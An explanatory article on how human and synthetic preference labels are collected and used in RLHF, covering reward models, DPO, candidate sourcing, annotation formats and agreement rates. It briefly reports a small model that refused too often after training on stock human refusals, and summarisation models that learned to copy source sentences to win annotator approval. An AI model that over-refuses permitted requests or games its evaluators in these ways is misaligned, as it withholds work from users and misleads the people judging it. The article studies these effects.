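# Human and synthetic preference labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback

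## What a preference record contains and how it is used in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements that one response is better than another. Developers apply it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, and often fails to answer questions. RLHF is one of several methods for turning it into an assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists two others in current use: training on example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

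The data for RLHF consist of preference records. An invented one might look like this:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | My sourdough starter smells of nail polish remover. Is it dead? |
| Response A | Probably not. That smell usually means the starter has run out of food. Throw most of it away, feed the rest with flour and water twice a day, and the smell should fade within a few days. |
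| Response B | Starters can develop many smells as the flour ferments, and this is one of them. If you are worried, it may be best to throw it away and begin again. |
| Preference label | A is better |

The prompt is the request, or the whole conversation so far, to which a model responds. A response is one complete answer to the prompt, written by a person or a model. Two responses to the same prompt form a preference pair, and the preference label is a judgment of which one is better. Some datasets also record the strength of the preference, such as "A is much better". Engineers usually store the preferred response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". In formulas, the prompt is *x*, the chosen response is *y<sub>w</sub>* and the rejected response is *y<sub>l</sub>*.

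The labels "chosen" and "rejected" are relative. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that a model can learn from a comparison even when all the responses are correct or all are wrong. Response B contains little that is false, but it is vague, and a baker who followed it would lose a starter that a few feedings would probably have saved. It would have been the chosen response if it had been compared with one that recommended bleach.

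*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives a real record from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many different models. A person asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The record doesn't include the reason, which could have been the name, the fuller sentence or the advice.

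### Four contributions to one record

A label like "A is better" is hard to interpret without some knowledge of where the record came from. This includes who wrote the prompt, who or what wrote the responses, who decided what "better" meant (the criterion), and who or what made the choice.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the data used to train InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions, and contractors wrote the rest. OpenAI's models wrote the responses. A team of about 40 contractors served as annotators, comparing responses and recording which they preferred. The researchers set the criterion in written instructions, which left room for judgement. The annotators had to guess what customers wanted from their prompts,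 and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they could guess wrong. The criterion also changed during the project, from prioritising helpfulness to the user in the training data to prioritising truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had the same person write the prompts and choose between the responses. A crowdworker held a conversation with a model and picked one of two candidate responses at each turn. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. In one part of the project, though, the workers were trying to provoke harmful behaviour and were told to pick the *more* harmful response. Choosing A in that data means that A was worse, so anyone using the data to train a harmless model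 has to reverse the labels. Whether one person should do both jobs remains open. Lambert mentions the worry that such a person will reward a response for agreeing with them.

The table below lists the contributions for a human demonstration (an example answer that a person writes in full), the usual RLHF pair, and a pair labeled by an LLM judge (a language model instructed to pick the better response).

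| | Human demonstration | Standard RLHF pair | Pair with an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | User or annotator | User or annotator | User, annotator or model |
| Responses | Annotator writes one | Model writes both | Model writes both |
| Criterion | Developer's instructions | Developer's instructions plus the annotator's own judgement | Developer's written principle, as the judge applies it |
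| Choice | None | Annotator | LLM judge |

A human preference label is one that a person gave after comparing the two responses. A synthetic preference label is one that a model or a rule assigned without any person comparing the pair. One such rule is to choose the response with the correct sum. Only the bottom row of the table determines whether a label is human or synthetic. In a standard RLHF pair, a model wrote both responses, but the label is still human because a person read them and picked one.

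A label can also be synthetic when a person wrote part of the text being compared. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and some of their pairs included the summary written by the post's own author. The labels for those pairs would have been synthetic if a model had compared the summaries.

### The training sequence

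RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Annotators write example responses, called demonstrations, and the model trains to reproduce them word by word. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this step. The result is the first version of the policy, the name for the language model being trained. Bai and colleagues, however, trained their assistant without demonstrations.

Next, the policy answers each prompt in a set more than once. A language model draws each word from a probability distribution, so two runs on the sourdough prompt could well produce Response A and Response B. Developers prefer to use responses from the policy itself or a recent version of it, which they call on-policy data. Annotators then compare the responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which takes less reading than judging each pair separately. A ranking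 of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives thirty-six. The comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts.

In this sequence, the labels train a second network, the reward model, and affect the policy only through it. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, or score. It typically starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer. Training pushes the score of each chosen response above that of the rejected response it was paired with. This training uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores. The reward model can then score responses that no annotator has read.

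In the last step, reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts without human labels for this step. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from, because the reward model's scores are reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Developers can then sample responses from the improved policy, collect new comparisons, and repeat the process, as Anthropic did roughly once a week.

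So even in ordinary RLHF, a reward model scores the policy's outputs during training, and the annotators' choices influence the policy only through that model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) points this out and presents its own method, in which a model also supplies some of the labels, as a further step in the same direction. This is still a real change, because the reward model fits another model's choices rather than people's when the labels are synthetic.

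In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that a policy can train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Each update in direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a fixed copy of the starting model. Updates are largest for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. The policy does not have to generate responses during training. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO.

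Both routes take a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response as input. Neither calculation depends on who made the choice, so a synthetic label can replace a human one without changing the later steps.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

Reinforcement learning ordinarily needs a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, but for many goals nobody can write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The formula would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough version tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Most people, however, can recognise when the robot has succeeded. Giving a helpful answer about sourdough is the same kind of goal. Bai and colleagues expect human feedback to have its largest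 advantage on such goals, where people's intuitions are complex and easy to elicit but hard to formalise.

People could instead write good answers for the model to copy, but this is slow and expensive, and for properties such as tone or politeness there is no single correct answer to write. It also limits the model to what those people can produce. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base a research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They give yes-or-no questions as an exception, because checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as finding the answer. They think evaluation becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to write.

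Stiennon and colleagues describe another weakness of training a model to copy human text. The training objective penalizes every departure from the text, without distinguishing an invented fact from a harmless synonym, and it rewards imitating poor examples as well as good ones. Their experiment supports this argument. Annotators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with preference training to the original human summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only copied human summaries. Some of the advantage of preference training came from longer summaries, with length explaining about a third of the gap for their 6.7-billion-parameter models.

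Annotators compare two responses instead of scoring each one mostly for practical reasons. In early trials, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores, and their tests on artificial tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as scores (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). Christiano and colleagues had reached a similar view two years earlier, though they claimed that comparing was easier only in some domains.

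### A short history, 2017 to 2022

This line of work began in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari players rather than language models. A contractor watched two clips of one or two seconds each and compared them in about three to five seconds. Each record held the two clips and a label, with no prompt. The label put all the probability on one clip for a clear preference and half on each for a tie. The researchers discarded pairs that the contractor could not compare. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a reward function. Even this early work used synthetic labels as a baseline for the human ones, generated by a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score.

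Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Annotators picked the best of four continuations. Five thousand comparisons were enough to change the model's style, and people then preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well, because after 60,000 comparisons the models had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Annotators preferred the results even to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some annotators were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy, which would mean their preferences did not always reflect the quality of the summary.

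Stiennon and colleagues responded in 2020 with closer supervision of the annotators and larger models. In March 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to customer requests of any kind. Annotators preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The researchers claimed only to have aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and themselves. ChatGPT, released later that year, made RLHF widely known.

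In December 2022, Bai and colleagues described using a language model instead of people to label preferences for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI*. Crowdworkers supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, and the model labeled another 182,831 for harmlessness, about 57% of the total. The model read each harmlessness pair with one of 16 principles the researchers had written, such as "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?", and the probabilities it gave to the two options became the label. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the harmlessness prompts, and a model generated the rest. The later steps were the same as in RLHF. They called the procedure reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

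These recipes are four to nine years old, and little has been published since in comparable detail. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows what balance of human and AI preference data goes into the latest models. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them.

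## Where the compared responses come from, and why people rarely write them

An annotator can choose only between existing responses, called candidates, and in most RLHF projects a model has written all of them. The simplest way to produce two candidates for a prompt is to run one model twice. A setting called temperature controls how often the model departs from the most likely next word. At a low temperature, two answers to the sourdough question would be nearly identical, which leaves an annotator little to judge. A higher temperature makes them differ more, though some of the added variety is just error. Meta had this problem when it sampled non-English answers to fine-tune its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), high temperatures produced creative answers that also switched between languages for no reason, and Meta set the temperature to 0.6 in the final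 round.

Developers can also take the two responses from different models or from different versions of one model. Stiennon and colleagues mixed summaries from the current policy, its starting version, several baselines and the people who wrote the Reddit posts. Mixing sources gives annotators larger differences to judge and trains the reward model on comparisons between weak and strong text.

### Keeping the pool up to date

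According to Meta's account of Llama 3, the pool of models that supplied responses changed along with the policy. For text, Meta trained in six rounds and collected new preference labels in each. After every round, it deployed several models for annotators, who held conversations with them and compared responses from two different models at each turn. The models differed in their training data and recipes, so one might be better at code and another at general questions. Meta also trained a coding specialist and a multilingual specialist, partly to give annotators in those areas better responses to compare. The pool changed faster for questions about images, where Meta drew responses from its best recent models and updated the selection every week.

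That account dates from July 2024. Two more recent projects used fixed pools of models instead. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from NVIDIA, pairs responses from two different models, drawn from 17 that were popular when annotation began in August 2024. In *TaP* (2025), 65 models with 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters answered every prompt. That gives 2,080 possible pairs per prompt, far too many to label, so the researchers sorted the responses into five clusters of similar text and kept one from each, always including GPT-4's so that at least one candidate would be good. A fixed pool suits data that many teams will use, but most of the text each team gets comes from other people's models.

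### Why the candidates are rarely human

The most obvious reason people rarely write the responses is the amount of work involved. The average response in Llama 3's preference data was 284 tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), or roughly 200 English words. An annotator who had to write both responses in a pair would produce about 400 words before comparing them. Conversations add to the work. The average dialogue in that data had 3.8 turns, and an annotator cannot continue a conversation until a response arrives, so a human writer would have to be available throughout.

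Judging an answer is also easier than writing one, but the gap narrows as models improve. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using newer models to generate the responses as they became available. The share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over those weeks, because more of the pairs contained two good responses. An older Interconnects post, *How RLHF actually works*, describes the work first-hand. Its author had to compare pairs of coherent, multi-paragraph answers, usually decided on style, and relied on gut feeling about whether a date was right. Choosing was still quicker than writing two such answers, but a label made this way contains less information about quality. Comparisons are also expensive, and Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000.

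He believes that judging is easier than writing for models as well as people, but the evidence for models is less supportive. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language tasks, each in one form that asked for a written answer and another that asked the model to pick the right answer from a list. On ten of the tasks, at least one of the models beat people at writing and lost to them at picking. GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were plainly off-topic, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. Both models are long out of date, so the size of the gap means little now. We know that people find choosing easier than writing, but we need separate evidence that this holds for a model acting as judge.

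Another reason people rarely write the responses is that the reward model scores only the policy's text during reinforcement learning, so its training pairs should resemble that text. Suppose the policy starts opening every answer with a line of warm reassurance. A reward model trained on expert bakers' prose has no examples of an answer losing because of this habit, and may well score the habit highly. New pairs sampled from the policy let annotators vote against it. The Interconnects post says more generally that the reward model has to cover every kind of text that developers want the policy to handle.

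A similar argument applies to DPO. If the policy would almost never write the rejected response, making that response even less likely changes little that a user would notice. For Llama 3's DPO stage, Meta mainly used the newest batches of pairs, which came from the best models of earlier rounds. For its image models, it dropped older batches once they were too far from the current policy, for example because the underlying pretrained model had changed. However, Meta used preference data from all rounds for the text reward model, so it evidently thought older pairs were still useful there.

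It is uncertain how much on-policy data matters. Lambert cites research in which it proved particularly important, compared with public datasets that pool text from many popular models. But he concedes that the need for it is "not well documented" and points to companies' repeated rounds of training as indirect support. The argument explains why developers want the policy's own text rather than text from either human writers or other companies' models.

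If the human response usually wins in pairs of one human and one machine response, a reward model can fit the labels by learning to recognise human writing, without learning anything about quality. Human writing is often easy to recognise. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 native speakers who worked with language models told human from machine text with an average accuracy of 87.6% across 16 datasets in nine languages. The human texts had more exact names, dates and numbers, varied more in length and structure, and contained typos, while the machine texts had bullet points and Markdown formatting. A reward model that gave high scores to typos and plain paragraphs could fit such pairs very well, but it would then score responses poorly in reinforcement learning, where a model writes all of them.

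The worry is plausible, but Wang and colleagues didn't demonstrate it, because they tested people and automatic detectors and didn't train a reward model on mixed pairs. The same worry applies, to a lesser degree, to pairs from two different models. If one model is stronger and has a recognisable style, a reward model could learn to favour that style. Meta and NVIDIA both accepted that risk when they paired responses from different models.

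### Human-written refusals at Bilibili

Training on human text might also damage the policy directly, by pulling it towards text it would be unlikely to produce. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of building preference pairs for DPO. They were training a small chat model, with 1.9 billion parameters, at the Chinese video company Bilibili, and wanted it to refuse dangerous requests. The first method took its chosen responses from a collection of refusals written by people, and used the model's ordinary responses as the rejected ones. The second instructed the model to refuse, and used the resulting refusal as the chosen response. Both methods always labelled the refusal as preferred, so no annotator compared the pairs.

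The human-written refusals had high perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For a response of *T* tokens it is

exp( −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*y<sub>t</sub>*) ),

where *p*(*y<sub>t</sub>*) is the probability that the model gave to each token, based on the prompt and the tokens before it. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had two equally likely tokens to choose from. At a perplexity of 50 it is as if there were fifty.

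Li and colleagues report that training towards the human refusals made the model refuse too often and caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities it had learned earlier. Training towards the model's own refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without these side effects, so the team used those. One likely explanation is that the model was unlikely to produce the human refusals itself, so learning them required large changes to parameters that also produce its other answers.

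This is the most direct evidence here against human-written candidates, but it is weak. Li and colleagues give no refusal rates or forgetting scores for the two versions, and they tested only one small model. Their printed example also suggests a different explanation. In response to a question about how to create a harmful computer virus, the human refusal is a stock apology that would fit any question, whereas the model's refusal mentions computer viruses. If a stock apology wins in many pairs, a model could learn to apologise whatever the question, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the apology. The Interconnects post describes the same kind of pair with a canned line and calls the right number of such pairs "extremely unclear". A fairer test would compare specific refusals written by people with equally specific ones written by the model.

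A model's own text may also contain nothing new for it to learn. Meta found that training its largest Llama 3 model on its own generated code didn't help and could make it worse. So Meta ran the code, fed errors back to the model for correction, and kept only solutions that passed the checks. This was supervised fine-tuning, not preference training, but it shows that text familiar to a model is not always good training data.

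### How human text does when it competes

Developers have less reason to put up with all of this because people often don't clearly prefer human answers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained two policies to summarise Reddit posts, one with human preference labels and one with labels from a model. Evaluators preferred the first policy's summaries to reference summaries written by the posters 80% of the time, and the second policy's 79% of the time. The reference summaries were fairly weak competition, because the posters had written them for other Reddit users and not to win a comparison.

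Crowdworkers in *The Generative AI Paradox* also often preferred GPT-4's answers to the human-written ones in the benchmarks. They tended to say that GPT-4's answers were longer, more elegantly written and more informative. Those who picked the human answer liked that it was short. Some of GPT-4's advantage may therefore have come from length, and annotators told to reward brevity might have chosen differently.

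In a more recent experiment, *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a text looks human and whether people like it. They took real answers from the question-and-answer site Quora, its Chinese counterpart Zhihu, and Reddit, and had language models answer the same questions. A hundred annotators compared pairs of one real and one machine answer, saying which looked more human-written and which they would rather like or endorse. The machine answer looked more human in only 6.7% of 134 comparisons, but it won 60.4% of the preference judgements. In over half the comparisons, the answer judged more human was not the one preferred.

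The 95% confidence interval for that 60.4% runs from 52.0% to 68.3%, so the machine's lead could be quite small. The annotators also answered both questions on the same screen, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one answer may have influenced the other. The real answers in their benchmark ranged from the least to the most popular replies to each question, so the machine's lead over them is weak evidence that it would beat the best answer a person could have given.

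Wang and colleagues got a more mixed result. Ten annotators, working on six datasets in Chinese, Russian and Arabic, chose the human text in about half of cases. They mostly preferred it where they could easily identify it, as with Chinese student essays, which they found more coherent and sincere than the machine's. On the datasets where they had trouble identifying the source, they preferred machine text in at least two thirds of cases. The researchers suspect that people favour human writing when they recognise it but otherwise lean towards machine text.

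I'd be careful with the two-thirds figure.

The annotators chose among one human text and two machine texts, the second of which was written with a prompt that asked for a more human style. An annotator choosing at random would pick a machine text two thirds of the time. Compared with that baseline, human writing did rather well overall, and the apparent preference for machine text on the harder datasets may be little more than chance. All ten annotators were NLP researchers, who are not typical readers.

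The human texts in these comparisons were existing posts, essays, news reports and benchmark answers. No one paid a skilled writer to produce the best possible answer to the prompt. The results are a good reason not to expect much from adding existing text to a candidate pool, but they don't show how a commissioned expert answer would do.

### Where people still write some of the text

A few preference datasets include human writing. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta introduced in 2022, consists entirely of it. Each of its roughly 385,000 pairs holds two Reddit comments on the same post. The chosen comment has the higher score and is not the older of the two. The age condition is needed because older comments are visible for longer and collect more votes for that reason alone.

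Because people wrote both comments, a reward model can't succeed by telling human text from machine text, but it still learns from text unlike the policy's. The labels come from human votes, but they don't quite qualify as human preference labels, because a voter may have read only one of the two comments and a rule turned the scores into a preference.

Editing a response is a compromise between writing one and choosing between two. After ranking two responses for Llama 3, annotators could improve the better one by editing it themselves or telling the model what to fix. Some records hold three responses, with the edited one ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. The edited response keeps most of the model's wording, so it should be closer to what the policy would write than an answer a person wrote from scratch. For questions about images, where small inaccuracies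 matter more, Meta made editing optional because it slows annotators down.

*HelpSteer3* (2025) also collected human edits and used them to train a separate model that revises another model's responses. The paper left out responses that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful or not helpful at all, because it found both kinds unsuitable for editing.

Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, always labels the example response from the fine-tuning data as chosen and the model's own response as rejected. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) start with a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. The model writes a response to each prompt in the fine-tuning data, then trains on the resulting pairs with a loss much like DPO's. The updated model writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

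SPIN deliberately trains the model to tell the two sources apart. The model improves by removing whatever distinguishes its text from the examples. Once nothing does, it can learn nothing more from the pairs, and the method gives it no reason to become better than the examples. SPIN reportedly succeeded where Bilibili had trouble, but its starting model had already trained on examples of the same kind, so they were less unfamiliar. In the main experiments, the examples also came from ChatGPT rather than people, through a collection of generated dialogues called UltraChat.

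### What a choice cannot express

The label "chosen" is only relative, so both responses in a pair may be wrong. Suppose a prompt asks how many bones a great white shark has, and one response says about 200 while the other says about 2,000. The correct answer is none, because shark skeletons are made of cartilage. An annotator might still reasonably pick the first response as less absurd, and the record would look the same as one in which the chosen response was correct.

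People sometimes reject every response when they have the option. Wang and colleagues let annotators answer "none of the above", and on a set of emotional questions from Zhihu, one annotator disliked both the human and the machine answers in 22% of cases. An interface without that option would have recorded a preference in each of those cases. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* could mark that neither response was valid, and the researchers removed any pair with even one such mark.

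Pairs in which both responses are bad can still train a reward model, but they cause problems when someone assumes the chosen response is good. The Interconnects post describes people who used the preferred responses from Anthropic's public dataset as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Many of those responses were muddled, and copying them made models less capable.

Annotators also can't choose an answer that no candidate gives. For example, a user might ask whether to move an ageing parent into a care home, and both responses might list pros and cons before recommending a talk with the family. Suppose one annotator thinks that children owe their parents care at home, and another thinks that the parent's own wishes settle the matter. They can't express this disagreement by choosing between the two responses. Each will pick the better-written list, and it will look from the labels as if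 they want the same thing.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents evidence that this happens widely. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 language models. Sampling one model several times at an ordinary temperature produced responses too similar for alignment methods to learn how people's preferences differed, even along well-known dimensions of values. More labels on the same pairs would not have helped, because the pairs didn't include the responses some people wanted.

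Their remedy was negatively correlated sampling. In ordinary sampling, each response is drawn independently, so the most common type of answer tends to fill the whole set. With negative correlation, the presence of one type makes another of the same type less likely. The researchers did this by prompting a model for responses that differ from one another, and found that it made diverse preferences easier to learn. They then used the technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of human preferences. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 of its prompts, so researchers can see where annotators disagree about the same candidates. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, so the dataset gives a fuller picture of each person's preferences.

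The clustering in *TaP* has a related aim, but it selects for differences in how another model represents the text. Two answers that recommend the same thing can fall into separate clusters because one is longer or uses a list. To choose candidates that express different values, someone must first decide which values matter, and that decision shapes the data before any annotator sees a pair.

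## How people choose between two responses

NVIDIA published the guidelines it gave annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which show a task from start to finish. The annotator sees a prompt, or a whole conversation, and two responses from different models. One example in the guidelines asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. Response 1 states that Spain won on 13 July in Munich, and Response 2 states that England won on 14 July in Berlin. The correct answer is that Spain won on 14 July in Berlin.

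The annotator first decides whether to rate the task. The guidelines list about ten reasons to flag a task and skip it, including personal data, requests for unsafe content, and requests for medical, legal or financial advice. Nobody labels a flagged task, so a reward model trained on the dataset can learn little about those subjects.

If the task passes, the annotator rates each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. The annotator also ticks boxes for faults such as missing information or an unwarranted refusal, and writes 50 to 250 words explaining each helpfulness score. Annotators may check facts with a search engine but may not use a chatbot.

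The annotator chooses between the responses only after this step. Six options range from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and a seventh is for pairs in which neither response is valid. Overall helpfulness should count most, followed by correctness and then clarity. Length and complexity should normally only settle a tie. In the football comparison, Response 1 should win because it correctly answers what the user asked, even though it contains two errors and Response 2 contains only one. An annotator who had scored the two responses 3 and 1 for helpfulness could choose either "better" or "much better".

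Finally, the annotator explains the choice in a sentence or two. NVIDIA searched these comments for keywords and found words about correctness and words about clarity each in about half of them, and words about length in nearly a third. The reasons people gave may differ from what swayed them.

### Conversations that continue

In Anthropic's helpful and harmless project, the annotator also took part in the conversation. At each turn, the annotator clicked one button in a row running from A to B to show which response was better and by how much. The chosen response then became part of the conversation, and the annotator replied to it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

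Each choice therefore affects which pairs come later. In the helpfulness conversations, workers chose the better response at every turn, so the conversations improved. Workers trying to provoke harmful behaviour chose the worse response each time, so their conversations became steadily more harmful. Bai and colleagues believed that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to continue conversations mostly from the better response.

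NVIDIA collected multi-turn data without live conversations. It took logs of people talking to ChatGPT, replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with text from other models, and asked annotators for a preference only on the last response. No model had to run during annotation, but a user's follow-up question could refer to something that was only in the original reply. The researchers read about a hundred of these conversations before annotation began and judged the problem rare enough to accept.

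### What each response format records

Most preference training uses only the winner of each pair, whatever the annotator entered. The table shows what each annotation format records and what is lost when only the winner is kept.

| Format | What it records | What a binary label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | The winner | Nothing, but the annotator could not say that the responses were close |
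| Graded scale with a tie | The winner and the strength of the preference, or a tie | The strength, and usually every tied pair |
| Graded scale without a tie | The winner and the strength | The strength, including any sign that the choice was nearly a guess |
| Ranking of several responses | A complete order, sometimes with ties | How far apart two responses were in the order |
| Absolute ratings | A score for each response | Whether the responses were good or bad |
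| Thumbs up or down | One verdict on one response | There is no pair, so there is no preference label to reduce |

The formats differ most in what happens when two responses seem equally good. OpenAI encouraged annotators to record ties in its InstructGPT interface, then dropped the tied pairs before training. Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but told workers to click near the middle if the responses were about equal. It then left out every comparison with the weakest grade, so both projects discarded pairs that the annotator could barely separate.

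NVIDIA wanted annotators to choose a response even in close cases. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of the current dataset, explains that this was meant to stop annotators from staying neutral and make them look harder at small differences. Annotators still need a way to handle real ties, and the newer guidelines tell them to slightly prefer the shorter response. If three annotators all see a tie and follow this rule, the dataset will list the shorter response as slightly better, and a reward model will train on that label as if all three had wanted a shorter answer.

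The strength of a preference can also depend on who organised the work. Two vendors supplied annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. In the parts that Scale AI managed, most labels clustered around a clear preference for one response, while in the multilingual part, which Translated managed, they clustered around the middle of the scale. NVIDIA suggests that the vendors may have trained people differently, and that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the models' responses differed less. Binary labels remove this inconsistency, but they also remove useful information about strength.

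A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, because each response can be compared with *K* − 1 others and *K*(*K* − 1) counts every pair twice. Ranking four responses in the order A, C, B, D therefore gives six pairs: A over C, A over B, A over D, C over B, C over D and B over D. If C and B tie, five usable pairs remain.

The six labels from a ranking of four responses contain less information than six separate judgements would. Six independent choices could come out in 64 different ways, but four responses have only 24 possible orders without ties. A ranking also can't show that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which separate comparisons sometimes reveal. Once the ranking is split into pairs, the best response's win over the worst looks the same as its win over the second best.

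Absolute ratings are the only format here that shows whether both responses were bad. A developer can turn them into pairs by matching the highest-rated response with a lower-rated one, as in the UltraFeedback dataset, but ratings are coarse. When NVIDIA's annotators both rated and compared the same responses for its earlier dataset, they consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Wang and colleagues also found in early experiments that direct comparisons produced better reward models than pairs derived from ratings. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that almost everyone trains on pairwise choices and keeps ratings as extra information.

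Chat products collect feedback in simpler ways. Thumbs up and thumbs down ratings are among the most common. Each rating applies to a single response, so training on it requires either a method designed for single-response ratings or a second response to the same prompt. Some products occasionally show users two responses and ask which they prefer. Lambert gives an example from ChatGPT in which the two answers had almost identical content, so his choice would have been weak evidence of quality. Companies may use these clicks for training or only to compare models. Users choose whether to click, so people with strong reactions are probably overrepresented.

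### Three documented collections

Two of the best-documented collections date from 2022 and one from 2025. The two from 2022 show how OpenAI and Anthropic worked then, and may not reflect what either does now.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | *HelpSteer3-Preference* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | About 40 contractors | About 30 regular workers, plus a larger occasional group | More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions |
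| Instructions | Detailed, with helpfulness first for the training labels | Short, with examples, and much left to the worker | Long, with five criteria in order of priority |
| Scale | Ranking of 4 to 9 responses, with ties | Eight points, no tie | Six points, no tie, plus "neither is valid" |
| Size | 33,207 training prompts | About 162,000 comparisons | 40,476 pairs |
| Reported agreement | 72.6% between annotators | About 63% between researchers and workers | Weighted kappa of 0.890, after filtering |

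For InstructGPT, contractors first gave each response a quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction or gave harmful advice. On a final page, they ranked all the responses to the prompt together. The rankings for the training prompts contain somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, counting ties, depending on how many responses the contractors ranked per prompt.

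Anthropic's dataset contains about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 from attempts to provoke harm. The company's more detailed instructions focused on honesty. It warned workers that the model made up websites and statistics, and gave the example of a response that quoted an exact fare for a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, although the model had no access to fares. It told workers never to reward such fabrications. Even so, Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred responses with broken links.

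The newest collection consists of general prompts (46%), code (22%), non-English prompts (20%), and STEM (12%). Annotators needed a relevant degree for STEM, software engineering experience for code, and fluency in the language for non-English prompts. Three to five people judged each pair independently.

### How to read the agreement figures

The agreement figures in the table measure different things. InstructGPT's 72.6% is the share of comparisons on which two annotators gave the same answer. The researchers who judged summaries for Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group of annotators, without a screening test, to see whether its results held for other people. These annotators agreed with one another slightly more often, at 77.3%.

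Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers 63% of the time on about 320 examples. The researchers suspected that these examples were unrepresentative because their reward model also did worse than usual on them.

Two people who guess at random between A and B will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* the agreement expected by chance, then

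κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 50% and there are no ties, 72.6% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.45, and 63% gives about 0.26.

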